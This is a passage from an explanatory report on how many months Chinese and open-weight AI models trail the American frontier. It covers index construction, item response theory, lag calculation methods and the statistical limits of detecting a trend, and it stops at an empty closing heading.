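# Has the time gap between American, Chinese and European AI developers stayed constant?

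## The question and the developers being compared

A few dozen companies build large AI models, and the most capable models come from the United States and China. Typically an American company releases a model that can do something new, and some months later a Chinese company releases one that does it about as well, by which time American models have improved further. Europe has fewer developers and is further behind. Researchers measure the delay in months, and the figure matters politically. *China's AI runs on American chips*, from 80,000 Hours, quotes David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, who put the American lead at "only six to nine months" and concluded that every month counts. Dario Amodei, who runs the American developer Anthropic, has argued that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as their lead over China allows. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable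 Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and getting no clear answer.

Both arguments rest on a number of months, and on whether that number is moving.

### Who is in the race

On the American side, OpenAI makes the GPT models behind ChatGPT, and Anthropic makes Claude. Google DeepMind makes Gemini. The research organisation Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind as both American and British, which complicates any European tally. Meta made the Llama models and now makes Muse. Elon Musk's xAI makes Grok and appears in recent rankings as SpaceXAI.

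The best-known Chinese developer is DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company whose R1 model set off a fall in American technology shares in January 2025. Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup, makes Kimi. Z.ai, which many sources still call Zhipu, makes GLM. Two much larger companies, Alibaba and ByteDance, compete with them. Alibaba makes the Qwen models. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, has a chatbot with about 380 million monthly users, according to 80,000 Hours. Europe's main developer is Mistral, in France.

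Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, ranks them in its *LLM Leaderboard*. In late 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 65 points, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is second. In mid-November, Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* placed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon just after Fable 5.2. On the leaderboard, Meta's Muse Wonder Full has 50 points. The highest-ranked Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, has 46, and Alibaba's Qwen4 Max has 43. Mistral Medium 3.5 has 5.

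Developers' rankings change quickly and are a poor measure of the time gap between them. In early September, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Moonshot and Z.ai ahead of Google. Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K3, was third in the world in July and ninth by September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*. A model drops one place whenever a rival passes it, however narrowly, so a month with many American releases can push a Chinese model down six places without adding much to the time by which it lags.

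### Scores, levels and months

Comparisons of AI developers rely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that testers use to score AI models. One current benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0, has 66 tasks that a model must do by typing commands into a computer, and an automatic check passes or fails each one. Another, HLE-Diamond, has 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge.

A single benchmark can mislead. On GDPval-AA, which compares models' work on professional tasks, Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* lists Kimi K3.1 Pro at 1856 and the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, at 1866, which is a tie given the margin of error of about 27 points either way. On the company's overall ranking, the same Kimi model is 19 points below the top. This is why an index, which combines several benchmarks in one score, is useful. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes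 the overall ranking as a weighted average of nine benchmarks, with a quarter of the weight each for office work, coding, science and general knowledge. Someone who cared only about office work would choose different weights and might find Chinese models closer to the lead.

Index scores are also comparable only within one version of the index. Claude Fable 5 scored 64.9 when Artificial Analysis (2026) announced its launch on June 9, but 60 in a June 17 snapshot on version 4.1 of the index. Kimi K3.1 Pro had 55 points when Willison, a software developer who blogs about new models, wrote about it, and the leader then had 58. Now it has 46 and the leader has 65. That change comes partly from a stronger leader and partly from harder tests, so the two pairs of scores don't show how much China's delay has grown.

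Comparisons across years therefore need a fixed scale. The one that appears most often is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into a single scale for comparing models over time (Epoch AI, *Epoch Capabilities Index*). OpenAI's GPT-4, from March 2023, scores about 126, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. In November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had set the record of 174.

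The frontier is the highest score on this scale that any model in a group has reached by a given date. A group may be a country or all models of a certain kind. A milestone is a level of capability together with the date on which a developer first reached it. The lag is how long after the leader the follower reaches the same level. The score gap is the difference in points between the leader and the follower on a given date.

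People often confuse the time lag with the score gap. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a June 2026 analysis by yaroslavvb, includes an example that shows the difference. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51 points on Artificial Analysis' index, a level OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier, which is the time lag. The best American model on the same day, Claude Fable 5, stood at 60, which makes the score gap 9 points.

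The gap in time and the gap in points need not move together either. If a follower always trails by exactly six months and the leader gains 10 points a year, the follower is 5 points behind. If the leader speeds up to 20 points a year, the follower is soon 10 points behind. A newspaper can then truthfully report that the gap has doubled, though the follower still trails by six months.

### What it means to match a milestone: o1 and R1

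On September 12, 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model. A reasoning model works through a problem in a long run of intermediate text before it answers, and o1 was much better at mathematics and programming than earlier chatbots. Epoch AI found that o1 led the ECI for a little over three months, the second-longest lead on record after GPT-4's, which lasted roughly a year.

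DeepSeek released R1, also a reasoning model, on January 20, 2025, and anyone could download it. American investors had assumed that China was much further behind, and within days the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a single trading session.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long before R1's release a proprietary model, one that the public could use but not download, first scored as high as R1 or higher. The gap was 130 days. Counting back from R1's release on January 20 gives September 12, the day of the o1 preview.

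"Matching" here means getting an equal score on the chosen scale. The two models may work differently internally and be good at different things. The catch-up time is the time from a leader's milestone to the follower's match, and it has no value until the match happens. It depends on the test and on which version of o1 is being compared. OpenAI released the full o1, which is stronger than the preview, in December 2024. On a test where R1 equals the full o1, DeepSeek's catch-up time was about six weeks. On a test where R1 scores lower, the catch-up time lasts until a later Chinese model matches o1. The first Chinese model to surpass GPT-4 on the ECI came in May 2024, after 14 months. Epoch AI could give no figure for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, in an analysis with data up to December 2025, because no Chinese model had yet passed it.

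The 130 days are the lag on the day the follower's model is released, when it is smallest. The lag then grows by a day every day until the follower releases something better. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published it for download on November 4, 2026, and 93 days behind 29 days later, on December 3, by Raschka's count.

### Why so many studies compare open with closed

Raschka's article is about open-weight models rather than China, and much of the other evidence is also about open-weight models. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose developer releases the trained weights for anyone to download and run. A closed model, such as Claude or GPT-6.2 Astra, is available only through its developer's service.

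There are two reasons to study how far open models lag behind closed ones. First, regardless of nationality, the lag indicates how long a new ability stays with the few companies that first built it, because once a model can be downloaded, its developer can no longer withdraw it or control who uses it. Second, the division between open and closed models is close to the division between China and the United States. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the American frontier models are closed, and Epoch AI found that the gap between the countries closely resembles the gap between the two kinds of model.

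The split between open-weight and closed models closely matches the split between Chinese and American developers, but there are sizeable exceptions. In 2023 the notable open-weight models came from Meta and Mistral, and Lambert's timeline has no Chinese entry until DeepSeek V2 in May 2024. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released that July, was only 71 days behind the closed frontier on Raschka's measure. A chart of open-weight lag that starts in 2023 therefore tracks Meta at first and Chinese developers later, which makes it harder to tell whether China's own lag has changed. American companies have kept releasing open models since. OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, with an ECI score of 140, practically the same as that of R1, released seven months earlier. Amazon released Ergo on December 1, 2026, and Raschka put it 175 days behind the closed frontier, which leaves the best American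 open model about three months behind the best Chinese one.

Some Chinese flagships are closed. Alibaba offered Qwen3-Max in 2025 only through its own service, and it has done the same with the larger Qwen 4, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. A study of open models excludes both. The problem is smaller for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot offered it as a service in October and published the weights in November, so the Chinese milestone is slightly earlier than the open-weight one.

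The published averages also differ. Epoch AI puts the lag of open-weight models since January 2026 at four months, and an earlier Epoch AI estimate put it at three. Its average for China's lag behind the United States since 2023 is seven months. These figures cover different periods, so they do not contradict each other, but the three- and four-month figures measure the lag of open-weight models rather than China's lag. Open-weight results are good evidence about China since early 2025, because Chinese companies have supplied most of the best open models since then, and weaker evidence about earlier periods.

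### What "constant" would mean

The lag climbs between releases and drops when a new model arrives, so a constant lag has to mean that, over several years, the lag in months shows no trend larger than the error in measuring it. Epoch's figures for China range from 4 to 14 months, with an average of 7. They would show a trend only if the long lags came at one end of the period and the short ones at the other.

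The error is larger than the averages suggest. R1 scores 139 on the ECI, with a range of roughly 137 to 141 according to Epoch AI. The top score rose from 150 to 174 between August 2025 and November 2026, or about 19 points a year, and at that pace a four-point uncertainty corresponds to two and a half months. Before 2025 the top score rose more slowly, so the same four points corresponded to more time. A change from six months to seven between one estimate and the next is therefore not evidence that the gap has grown.

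The average lag can also stay steady while the lag on individual measures changes. In *Prediction*, the AI company Doubleword calculated the open-weight lag on 18 measures, and the line through the averages is almost flat, at just under five months. But the lag on coding had fallen from 15 months to one or two, while the lag on most of the other measures had grown moderately. Whether the gap stayed constant therefore depends on whether one is interested in the average or in coding.

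Sources disagree about how the time gap between American and Chinese developers is changing. Some say China's lag has held steady at a little over half a year, and ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* still put it at six to seven months in December 2026. Others say China is catching up. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3 percent, the lowest on record, though that figure compares performance scores rather than time. Others expect the lag to grow, to as much as nine months according to Tom's Hardware, as Chinese companies lose access to American chips and find it harder to train their models on the outputs of American ones.

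## How a lag in months is calculated

Part of that disagreement comes from how the lag is calculated. The same table of scores can give an average Chinese lag of four and a half months or six, depending on which days are included in the average. A two-point change in a single model's score can change its lag by four months.

### The procedure

It begins with a score for every model on one scale. Next comes each country's frontier. Going through the models in order of release, one keeps only those that beat everything the country had released before. The best score so far then forms a staircase, flat between records and never going down. The last step takes a follower's model with score c and release date t, and looks for the first date on which the leader's staircase stood at c or higher. If F(s) is the leader's best score up to date s, then

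lag = t − (the earliest date s with F(s) ≥ c)

In Epoch AI's scores as of September 1, 2026, for example, Alibaba's reasoning model Qwen3-235B-Thinking, released on July 25, 2025, has 144.77 points on the ECI. At the end of March 2025, the highest-scoring American model was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, slightly lower at 144.63. The American frontier first matched or exceeded Qwen3's score on April 16, when OpenAI released o3, which has 147.06. The lag is therefore the 100 days from April 16 to July 25.

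The release of o3 took the American frontier from below Qwen3's level to more than two points above it. Frontiers always move in jumps, so the rule usually counts from a model that is somewhat better than the follower's. Counting instead from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the last American record that Qwen3 beat, gives a lag of 116 days.

The choice matters much more for DeepSeek's R1, which scored 139.72 points. R1 came out 34 days after the full o1 (142.67) and 130 days after o1-mini (136.64), the last American record that it beat. Raschka's 130 days for R1 was based on scores that put o1-preview equal to R1, whereas Epoch's scores put o1-preview four points below R1.

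The treatment of ties also affects the lag. In its comparison of the United States and China, Epoch AI calculates the lag for every day, not only for release days, and treats scores within one point of each other as equal. DeepSeek-V3.2, released on December 1, 2025, has 146.47 points, slightly fewer than o3, so without the one-point tolerance its lag is 229 days. With the tolerance, the two models tie, and the lag is counted from June 10, when the United States pulled ahead of that level with OpenAI's release of o3-pro. This reduces the lag to 174 days.

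A cruder method doesn't require a common scale. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, ran open and closed models on 70 of its own cybersecurity tasks, with five attempts at each. It then paired models that did about equally well and counted the months between their releases. This works well for models that were all run on the same test, but it can't compare GPT-4 with a model from 2026, because a test that was hard for GPT-4 is trivial now.

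### One scale from many benchmarks

Item response theory (IRT) solves this problem. It comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams. The simplest version gives every model one number, its ability θ, and every task one number, its difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. A model one unit above the difficulty succeeds 73 percent of the time, and a model one unit below succeeds 27 percent of the time. A computer looks for the abilities and difficulties that best reproduce the whole table of passes and failures, so a task that only strong models solve gets a high difficulty, and a model that solves such tasks gets a high ability. Two models that have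 no tasks in common can still be compared, as long as other models took tasks from both sets.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body within the standards agency NIST, uses this one-parameter version. Its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026) put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1260 points and the DeepSeek model at 800. The gap is easier to interpret in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Under the formula, a model's odds on a task are e^(θ − δ), so dividing one model's odds by another's on the same task cancels the difficulty and leaves a ratio that depends only on the two abilities. CAISI scales its scores so that 400 points correspond to a factor of 10 in the odds. The 460-point gap therefore means that GPT-5.5's odds of success on a given task are 10^(460/400), or about 14, times those of DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each score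 has a margin of 28 points either way, which puts the factor between about 11 and 18 if the two errors are independent.

How large the gap looks in percentages depends on the task. On tasks where DeepSeek V4 Pro succeeds 50 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed 93 percent of the time, and where DeepSeek succeeds 10 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 should reach 61 percent. Where DeepSeek already succeeds 95 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 can lead by at most five points. Both models scored 96 percent or more on CAISI's three mathematics competitions, so those results alone show almost no gap.

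The factor of 14 applies to single tasks, and the gap is smaller in averages over a whole benchmark. On the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, the two models scored 79 and 46 percent, a factor of about four in the odds of success. A benchmark includes tasks that both models solve and tasks that neither can, and both kinds bring the averages closer together. The two models may also be closer on puzzles than they are overall.

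The lag also depends on which benchmarks are included and how they are weighted. CAISI gave equal weight to each of five domains, so mathematics, where the models were nearly tied, counted as much as cybersecurity, where they were far apart. Two months later, the listed results in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covered four domains and left out the abstract puzzles, so scores from the two reports are not comparable. The later report also fitted a straight line through each country's record-setting models from o1 onwards. The horizontal distance between two such lines is another measure of the lag. It is smoother than the one from the staircase, but it assumes that each country improves at a steady pace.

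The ECI uses a relative of the same formula. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, worked with average scores on whole benchmarks, because for many benchmarks nobody publishes the results on single questions. They also gave each benchmark a slope α:

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. A steep slope means that scores rise quickly over a narrow range of capability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty. To go from an expected score of 20 percent to 80 percent, a model needs about 13 more ECI points on ARC-AGI, which has a steep slope, and about 35 more on WeirdML. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating two models whose capability is close to its difficulty, but nearly useless for models far above or below that level.

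The original data set had 179 models and 38 benchmarks but only 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible combinations, so the formula has to compensate for the missing ones. Ho and colleagues point out that working with averages has a drawback. Splitting one benchmark into two halves would double its influence on the index, even though no model had answered a new question. They also found that Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicted, and worse on one that uses images. A lag on such an index is a lag in whatever the benchmarks have in common, and a developer that concentrates on one skill can be much better at it than its index score suggests.

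The scale's zero and the size of a point are arbitrary, as they are for temperature. Epoch AI fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It refits all the scores whenever new results come in, and according to its *FAQ*, scores can then shift slightly even for models with no new data. These shifts can change which models are on the frontier. In a table that ended in December 2025, DeepSeek-V3.2 had 144.60 points, fewer than Qwen3, and so was not a Chinese record. By September 2026 it had 146.47 and was one. Any calculation of lags therefore has to take all its scores from a single version of the table.

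### How far one lag can move

Epoch gives each score a 90 percent interval. For Qwen3-235B-Thinking, it runs from 142.65 to 147.60, about five points. Repeating the calculation at both ends of the interval shows how uncertain the 100-day lag is.

At the low end, the first American model at that level is o1, released on December 17, 2024, and the lag is 220 days. At the high end, o3-pro falls just short at 147.51, and no American model reaches 147.60 until GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, 13 days after Qwen3's release. The lag is then minus 13 days, meaning that China would have had the world's highest-scoring model during that time.

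Because the staircase rises in steps, a small change in score can change the lag by months. The low end of Qwen3's interval is only 0.02 points below o1. If Qwen3 scored 0.03 points higher, the low end would be above o1, the first model to match it would be Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the lag at that end would drop from 220 days to 116. In an earlier version of the table, from Epoch AI's work on the speed of progress, Qwen3's central lag is also 100 days, but the interval runs from 45 to 220 days.

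Models that few people have tested can have even wider intervals. The interval for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, is 17 points wide. If its true score were at the upper end, the model would have been the best in the world for more than five months, which is implausible.

Changing one score while holding the others fixed probably exaggerates the uncertainty. If a benchmark is harder than estimated, Qwen3 and o3 were both underrated on it, and correcting this would raise both and leave the lag about the same. The better method is to draw many plausible versions of the entire table, calculate the lag in each, and report the range. Epoch uses 500 resampled versions in this way when it estimates how fast the frontier advances. Even so, the lag for any single model is approximate, and only averages over many models are much use for measuring a trend.

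### Catch-up time and unmatched milestones

Catch-up time turns the question around:

catch-up time = (first date on which the follower reaches the milestone) − (date on which the leader reached it)

The wait for o3 to be matched ended after 286 days, when Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 with 148.22 points on January 27, 2026. Kimi K2.5's own lag was 173 days, because GPT-5 had been the first American model to reach its level, in August 2025. The two figures for the same release differ by almost four months.

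*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of open and closed models, calls these the forward-looking and the backward-looking question, and notes that only the backward-looking one can be answered for today's best models. As a compromise, it records how long each gap had lasted when an open model closed it, and files that length under the open model's release date. A reader objected that this put Kimi K2.5 ten months behind in one place. In a reply under the analysis, its author agreed that the model was closer than that, but said that a gap of around ten months had existed and had to be counted somewhere.

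Catch-up times are incomplete for recent records because some have not been matched yet. In Epoch's September table, seven American models set records during 2025, and Chinese models have since matched all seven, after 208 days on average. Four more American models set records in 2026, and by September 1 China had matched only GPT-5.3 Codex, after 161 days. Averaging only the matched records leaves out the other three, which makes China appear to catch up a month and a half faster than it did in 2025.

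But GPT-5.4 Pro had by then gone 180 days without a match, so its catch-up time must be longer than 161 days. GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5 had not been matched either. Codex, the oldest of the four, was 208 days old on September 1, so no 2026 milestone could have entered the average with a longer time than that, however slow China was. Even if nothing had changed since 2025, the 2026 figure would look like an improvement because the slower matches would be missing from it.

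Statisticians call these unmatched milestones censored. The same problem arises in medical trials that end while some patients are still alive. The remedy is to count them as "at least 180 days", "at least 131 days" and so on, or to leave out the most recent period. The lag at release avoids the problem because both of its dates are in the past.

### Turning points into months and back

A follower with a lag of L months has the score that the leader had L months ago. The score gap between them is whatever the leader has gained since. In symbols, the gap is F(t) − F(t − L), and a gain over a period is the average speed times the length of the period. So

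score gap ≈ frontier speed × lag

This calculation is only approximate because the frontier moves in jumps. When Qwen3 came out, the predicted gap was 3.8 points (14 points a year over 100 days), but the actual gap to o3-pro was 2.7. The predicted and actual gaps are closer when averaged over many months.

The speed has changed a great deal. Epoch AI finds that the record among non-reasoning models rose by 6 points a year, and that since the first reasoning models in September 2024 the frontier has risen by 14. Suppose a follower stays exactly seven months behind throughout:

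| Frontier speed | Lag | Score gap |
|---|---|---|
| 6 points a year | 7 months | 3.5 points |
| 14 points a year | 7 months | 8.2 points |

The gap in points more than doubles while the lag stays the same. Another of Epoch's fits has the pace rising from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year in April 2024, which widens the gap from 4.9 points to 9.0 at the same lag. Conversely, under the first fit, a follower that always trails by 7 points is 14 months behind at the slower pace and six months behind at the faster one, so it appears to be catching up quickly. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi wrote that Moonshot's model was fewer months behind than earlier ones had been, "but the months are denser now".

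The identity is also a quick check on published numbers. Epoch AI reports that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months and 8 points. At that ratio the frontier would gain 24 points a year, far more than 14. In Epoch's September table the record score rose from 155.1 points in December 2025 to 161.7 in April 2026, or about 18 points a year. Rounding can explain most of the difference between 24 and 18, since a lag of four and a half months and a gap of 7.5 points would give 20.

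Ho and colleagues used the same conversion to compare developers. The ten best models were within 0.2 units of one another on the index's original scale, and the frontier gained 0.55 units a year. Dividing 0.2 by 0.55 gives a gap of a little over four months. The yearly gain had an error range of 0.45 to 0.67 units, so the gap could be anywhere from three and a half months to a little over five.

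For the future, the leader's speed is the wrong one to divide by. How long a follower needs to reach today's frontier depends on how fast the follower moves. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on agreements to restrain AI development, works this out for a leader that has stopped. The follower gains a points a year from its own research and also absorbs a fraction d of the remaining gap G each year, through published ideas and other leakage. Its catch-up time is then

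(1/d) × ln(1 + dG/a)

A follower that is 8 points behind, gains 10 points a year from its own research and gains half of the remaining gap each year through leakage would reach the leader's current level in about eight months. Without leakage, it would take 8/10 of a year, or nearly ten months. Two followers with the same lag today can therefore take quite different times to reach that level.

### The sawtooth

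The Chinese frontier stands still between releases, so a graph of the daily lag looks like the teeth of a saw, with a steady climb and then a sudden drop. Calculated from Epoch's September table with the strict rule, the last five teeth are:

| Chinese model that started the tooth | Release | First American model at its level | Lag at release | Lag at the end of the tooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | July 25, 2025 | o3 | 100 days | 285 days |
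| Kimi K2.5 | January 27, 2026 | GPT-5 | 173 days | 242 days |
| GLM-5.1 | April 7, 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro | 140 days | 181 days |
| Qwen3.7-Max | May 19, 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 159 days | 216 days |
| Kimi K3 | July 16, 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 133 days | 180 days by September 1 |

Two DeepSeek models and Kimi K2 Thinking set three more Chinese records during the lag's long first rise. None of them shortened the lag, because a new Chinese record does that only if it passes another American record. All three models scored between Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, as Qwen3 had, so the lag was still counted from April 16.

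The low and high points of each tooth correspond to the two earlier measures. The low point is the lag at release, and the high point is a catch-up time, to within a day. For example, o3 went unmatched for 286 days, and the lag was 285 days on the day before Kimi K2.5 was released.

Studies that seem to contradict each other may only be measuring the lag at different points between releases. The five lags at release average 141 days, or 4.6 months, while the daily lag from July 2025 to September 2026 averages 187 days, or 6.1 months. Epoch's seven-month average for China since 2023 is a daily average, and Raschka's figures for single models are lags at release. A reporter writing the week after a big Chinese release will find a shorter lag than one writing the week before, though neither has made a mistake.

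### How large a change the data could reveal

From September 2024 to July 2026, 14 Chinese models set a national record on Epoch's scale. Their lags at release ranged from 34 days for R1 to 236 days for Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus. The standard deviation, which measures spread around the average, was about 55 days.

The first seven lags average 123 days and the last seven average 175. With a standard deviation of 55 days, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 55 × √(1/7 + 1/7), or about 29 days. A real change would have to be about three times that, or around 90 days, for the comparison to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it at the usual 5 percent threshold for a false alarm. The observed increase is 52 days, which chance alone could produce.

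Even this is too generous, because the calculation treats the 14 lags as independent. They are measured from only eight American releases, and four of the lags are measured from o3. If there are really only eight independent data points, the smallest reliably detectable change is more than four months. A slow drift is no easier to detect. If the lag grew by one month every year, the drift over this period would be barely larger than its standard error.

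Searching the series for a turning point makes false alarms more likely. Ho and colleagues tested a similar search on simulated data, looking for sudden doublings in the speed of the frontier. It usually found a real doubling within two or three months, but it also detected an acceleration in 38 percent of the simulations that had none. Their test covered only one frontier, whereas a lag depends on two.

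Detecting a change in the lag as small as six weeks, rather than three months, would take four times as many records, and at the recent rate China would need more than seven years to set them.

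## The case that the gap has held steady

If the American and Chinese frontiers rise at the same speed, the time lag between them stays the same, apart from fluctuations caused by release dates. In Epoch AI's scores as of September 1, 2026, the two speeds are nearly equal. The American frontier has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. A straight line through the 14 Chinese records since then rises 13 points a year, with a standard error of about one point.

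American and Chinese gains are also similar over a longer period. DeepSeek V2 was 3 points behind the best American model when it was released on May 7, 2024. From then until Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, the American record rose by 34.9 points and the Chinese record by 32.7. If the American record rose by 14 points a year and the Chinese record by 13, the lag would grow by about a month every year, which is too little to detect in so few releases.

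### The lags between the United States and China

Epoch AI's own comparison of the United States and China uses data up to December 2025 and finds an average daily lag of seven months, with a range of four to 14. It leaves out the first record on each side, Meta's LLaMA-65B and the Chinese Baichuan1-7B, because ECI data begin in January 2023 and these two models were probably not at the true frontier. Every model that led the index in this period was American.

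The maximum of 14 months was the wait for a Chinese match to GPT-4. Moonshot matched o3 in January 2026, ending a second long wait. That wait had lasted about eight months when the data ended, and at the time it could easily have looked like the start of a widening gap. By April, a new Chinese record was again less than five months behind.

Epoch AI publishes only the average, shortest and longest lags, but its scores are enough to calculate each one. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, an analysis on Substack, points out that counting from the American model that scores just above the Chinese one makes the lag too short, while counting from the one just below makes it too long. The table gives both counts for every Chinese record in the September scores, starting with DeepSeek-V2.

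| Chinese record | Release | Days since the American record just above | Days since the American record just below |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | May 7, 2024 | 420 | – |
| Qwen2-72B | June 7, 2024 | 451 | – |
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 19, 2024 | 91 | 129 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 26, 2024 | 105 | 189 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 20, 2025 | 34 | 130 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May version) | May 28, 2025 | 162 | 258 |
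| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | July 25, 2025 | 100 | 116 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | September 29, 2025 | 166 | 182 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 6, 2025 | 204 | 220 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 1, 2025 | 229 | 245 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 27, 2026 | 173 | 231 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | March 31, 2026 | 236 | 294 |
| GLM-5.1 | April 7, 2026 | 140 | 182 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 20, 2026 | 153 | 195 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | May 19, 2026 | 159 | 182 |
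| Kimi K3 | July 16, 2026 | 133 | 161 |

The first two models have no second figure because the only American record below them is LLaMA-65B. Chinese models from 2023 are missing because their American counterparts, such as the original GPT-3.5, came out before the data begins.

From September 2024 onwards, the lag averages 149 days (about five months) on the first count and 194 days (about six and a half months) on the second. Epoch AI's minimum of four months fits the second count better, since R1 was only a month behind on the first. The four latest records, from April to July 2026, have similar lags, at 133 to 159 days on the first count and 161 to 195 on the second. DeepSeek-V3, a year and a half earlier, lagged by 105 and 189 days respectively.

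Catch-up times don't show a clear change either. The six American records of 2024, from Claude 3 Opus to the full o1, went unmatched for an average of 172 days, compared with 208 days for the seven records of 2025. The difference of 36 days has a standard error of 26 days, so it could easily be due to chance.

### Open and closed models

Epoch AI has also estimated the lag of open-weight models twice, with similar results. In October 2025, it put the average lag since January 2023 at three and a half months (rounded down to three in the headline), with a score gap of about 7 points. In May 2026, it put the averages since January 2026 at four months and 8 points, and described the gap as slightly larger than before.

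The small increase is well within the margin of error. The October estimate has a 90 percent interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months, and its score gap could be anywhere from 0 to 14 points. The interval includes the later estimate of four months, but it also allows for the lag to have doubled from two months to four, so the agreement between the averages is weaker evidence of a steady gap than it seems.

The October average also covers periods when the gap was very different in size. Epoch AI notes that it sometimes closed completely. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was on a par with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best closed model, until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024.

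The May figures imply that the closed frontier gains 24 points a year, and the October figures imply the same rate (7 points in three and a half months). The trend in Epoch AI's scores is slower, at 14 points a year.

Rounding accounts for a little of this, but the main reason is how Epoch AI treats near-ties. For the May estimate, Epoch AI counted an open model as having caught up with a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of the resampled versions of the index. An open model can therefore count as having caught up even when the closed one is probably somewhat better, which shortens the lag in months. The score gap is the difference between the two best scores on each day, with no allowance for near-ties.

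When Epoch AI required the open model to score higher outright, the lag rose from four months to six. A gap of 8 points over six months equals 16 points a year, which is close to the trend.

The October figures have the same allowance for ties, but Epoch AI also averaged the gap in months over score levels and the gap in points over dates. GPT-4 held the record for almost a year, during which the best open models were between 8 and 16 points behind it. Each day of that period adds a large gap to the average in points, while GPT-4's score counts as a single level in the average in months, however long the record lasted.

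The stricter figure of six months agrees well with the data for China. In the September scores, with no allowance for ties, China's daily lag averages 203 days, or 6.7 months, from January 1 to May 28, 2026, close to the seven-month average Epoch AI had found for the preceding years.

*Epoch AI's Open-weight models*, a dated list of its work on the subject, has no overall estimate newer than the one from May, but it has two newer estimates for single skills. In September 2026 Epoch AI reported that open models were about seven months behind at reasoning about photos of half-built IKEA furniture. The best score on that test had risen from 28 to 80 percent in ten months. In October Epoch AI put Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open model on its cybersecurity index, six to seven months behind the closed frontier. These figures measure the size of the lag, but neither has an earlier figure to compare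 it with, so we can't tell from them whether the lag is growing or shrinking.

### A second index

A steady lag on the ECI could be specific to that index. Raschka's December 2026 calculation instead uses the Artificial Analysis Progress Index. Unlike the company's better-known Intelligence Index, the Progress Index puts old and new models on a common scale.

Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in July 2024, DeepSeek-R1 130 days in January 2025, Kimi K3 95 days in the summer of 2026 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days in November. The lag averaged 90 days across the four releases, and it rose and then fell. By December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag had grown to 93 days. It had 337 points, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached at the beginning of September, and the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368.

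Four models is a very small sample, though, and the first of them is American. None of the four came out between R1 in January 2025 and Kimi K3 in July 2026, when China's lag on the ECI rose to its longest since the summer of 2024. The ECI lags of R1 and Kimi K3 alone would not show that rise either. The two indexes also give different lags for Kimi K3, 95 days on the Progress Index and 133 on the ECI.

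China's lag may have been shorter than the 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, since Moonshot had offered the model as a service in October. Counted from then, the lag was between one and two months, which would be shorter than any Chinese lag on the ECI except R1's 34 days.

Raschka's figures do count against the idea that the lag has been shrinking towards zero. In mid-2026, Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026) fitted a straight line to the falling lag on one benchmark and extended it to zero. The forecast was partly a joke, and Doubleword went on to show that other benchmarks gave different results. On 3 December, the best open model was still three months behind.

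An online forum post, *how far do open weights trail the frontier*, raises a similar doubt about a chart based on an Artificial Analysis index, in which the lag seemed to shrink sharply at the end. It redraws the chart using the ECI and gets a noticeably different curve.

### How steady is it?

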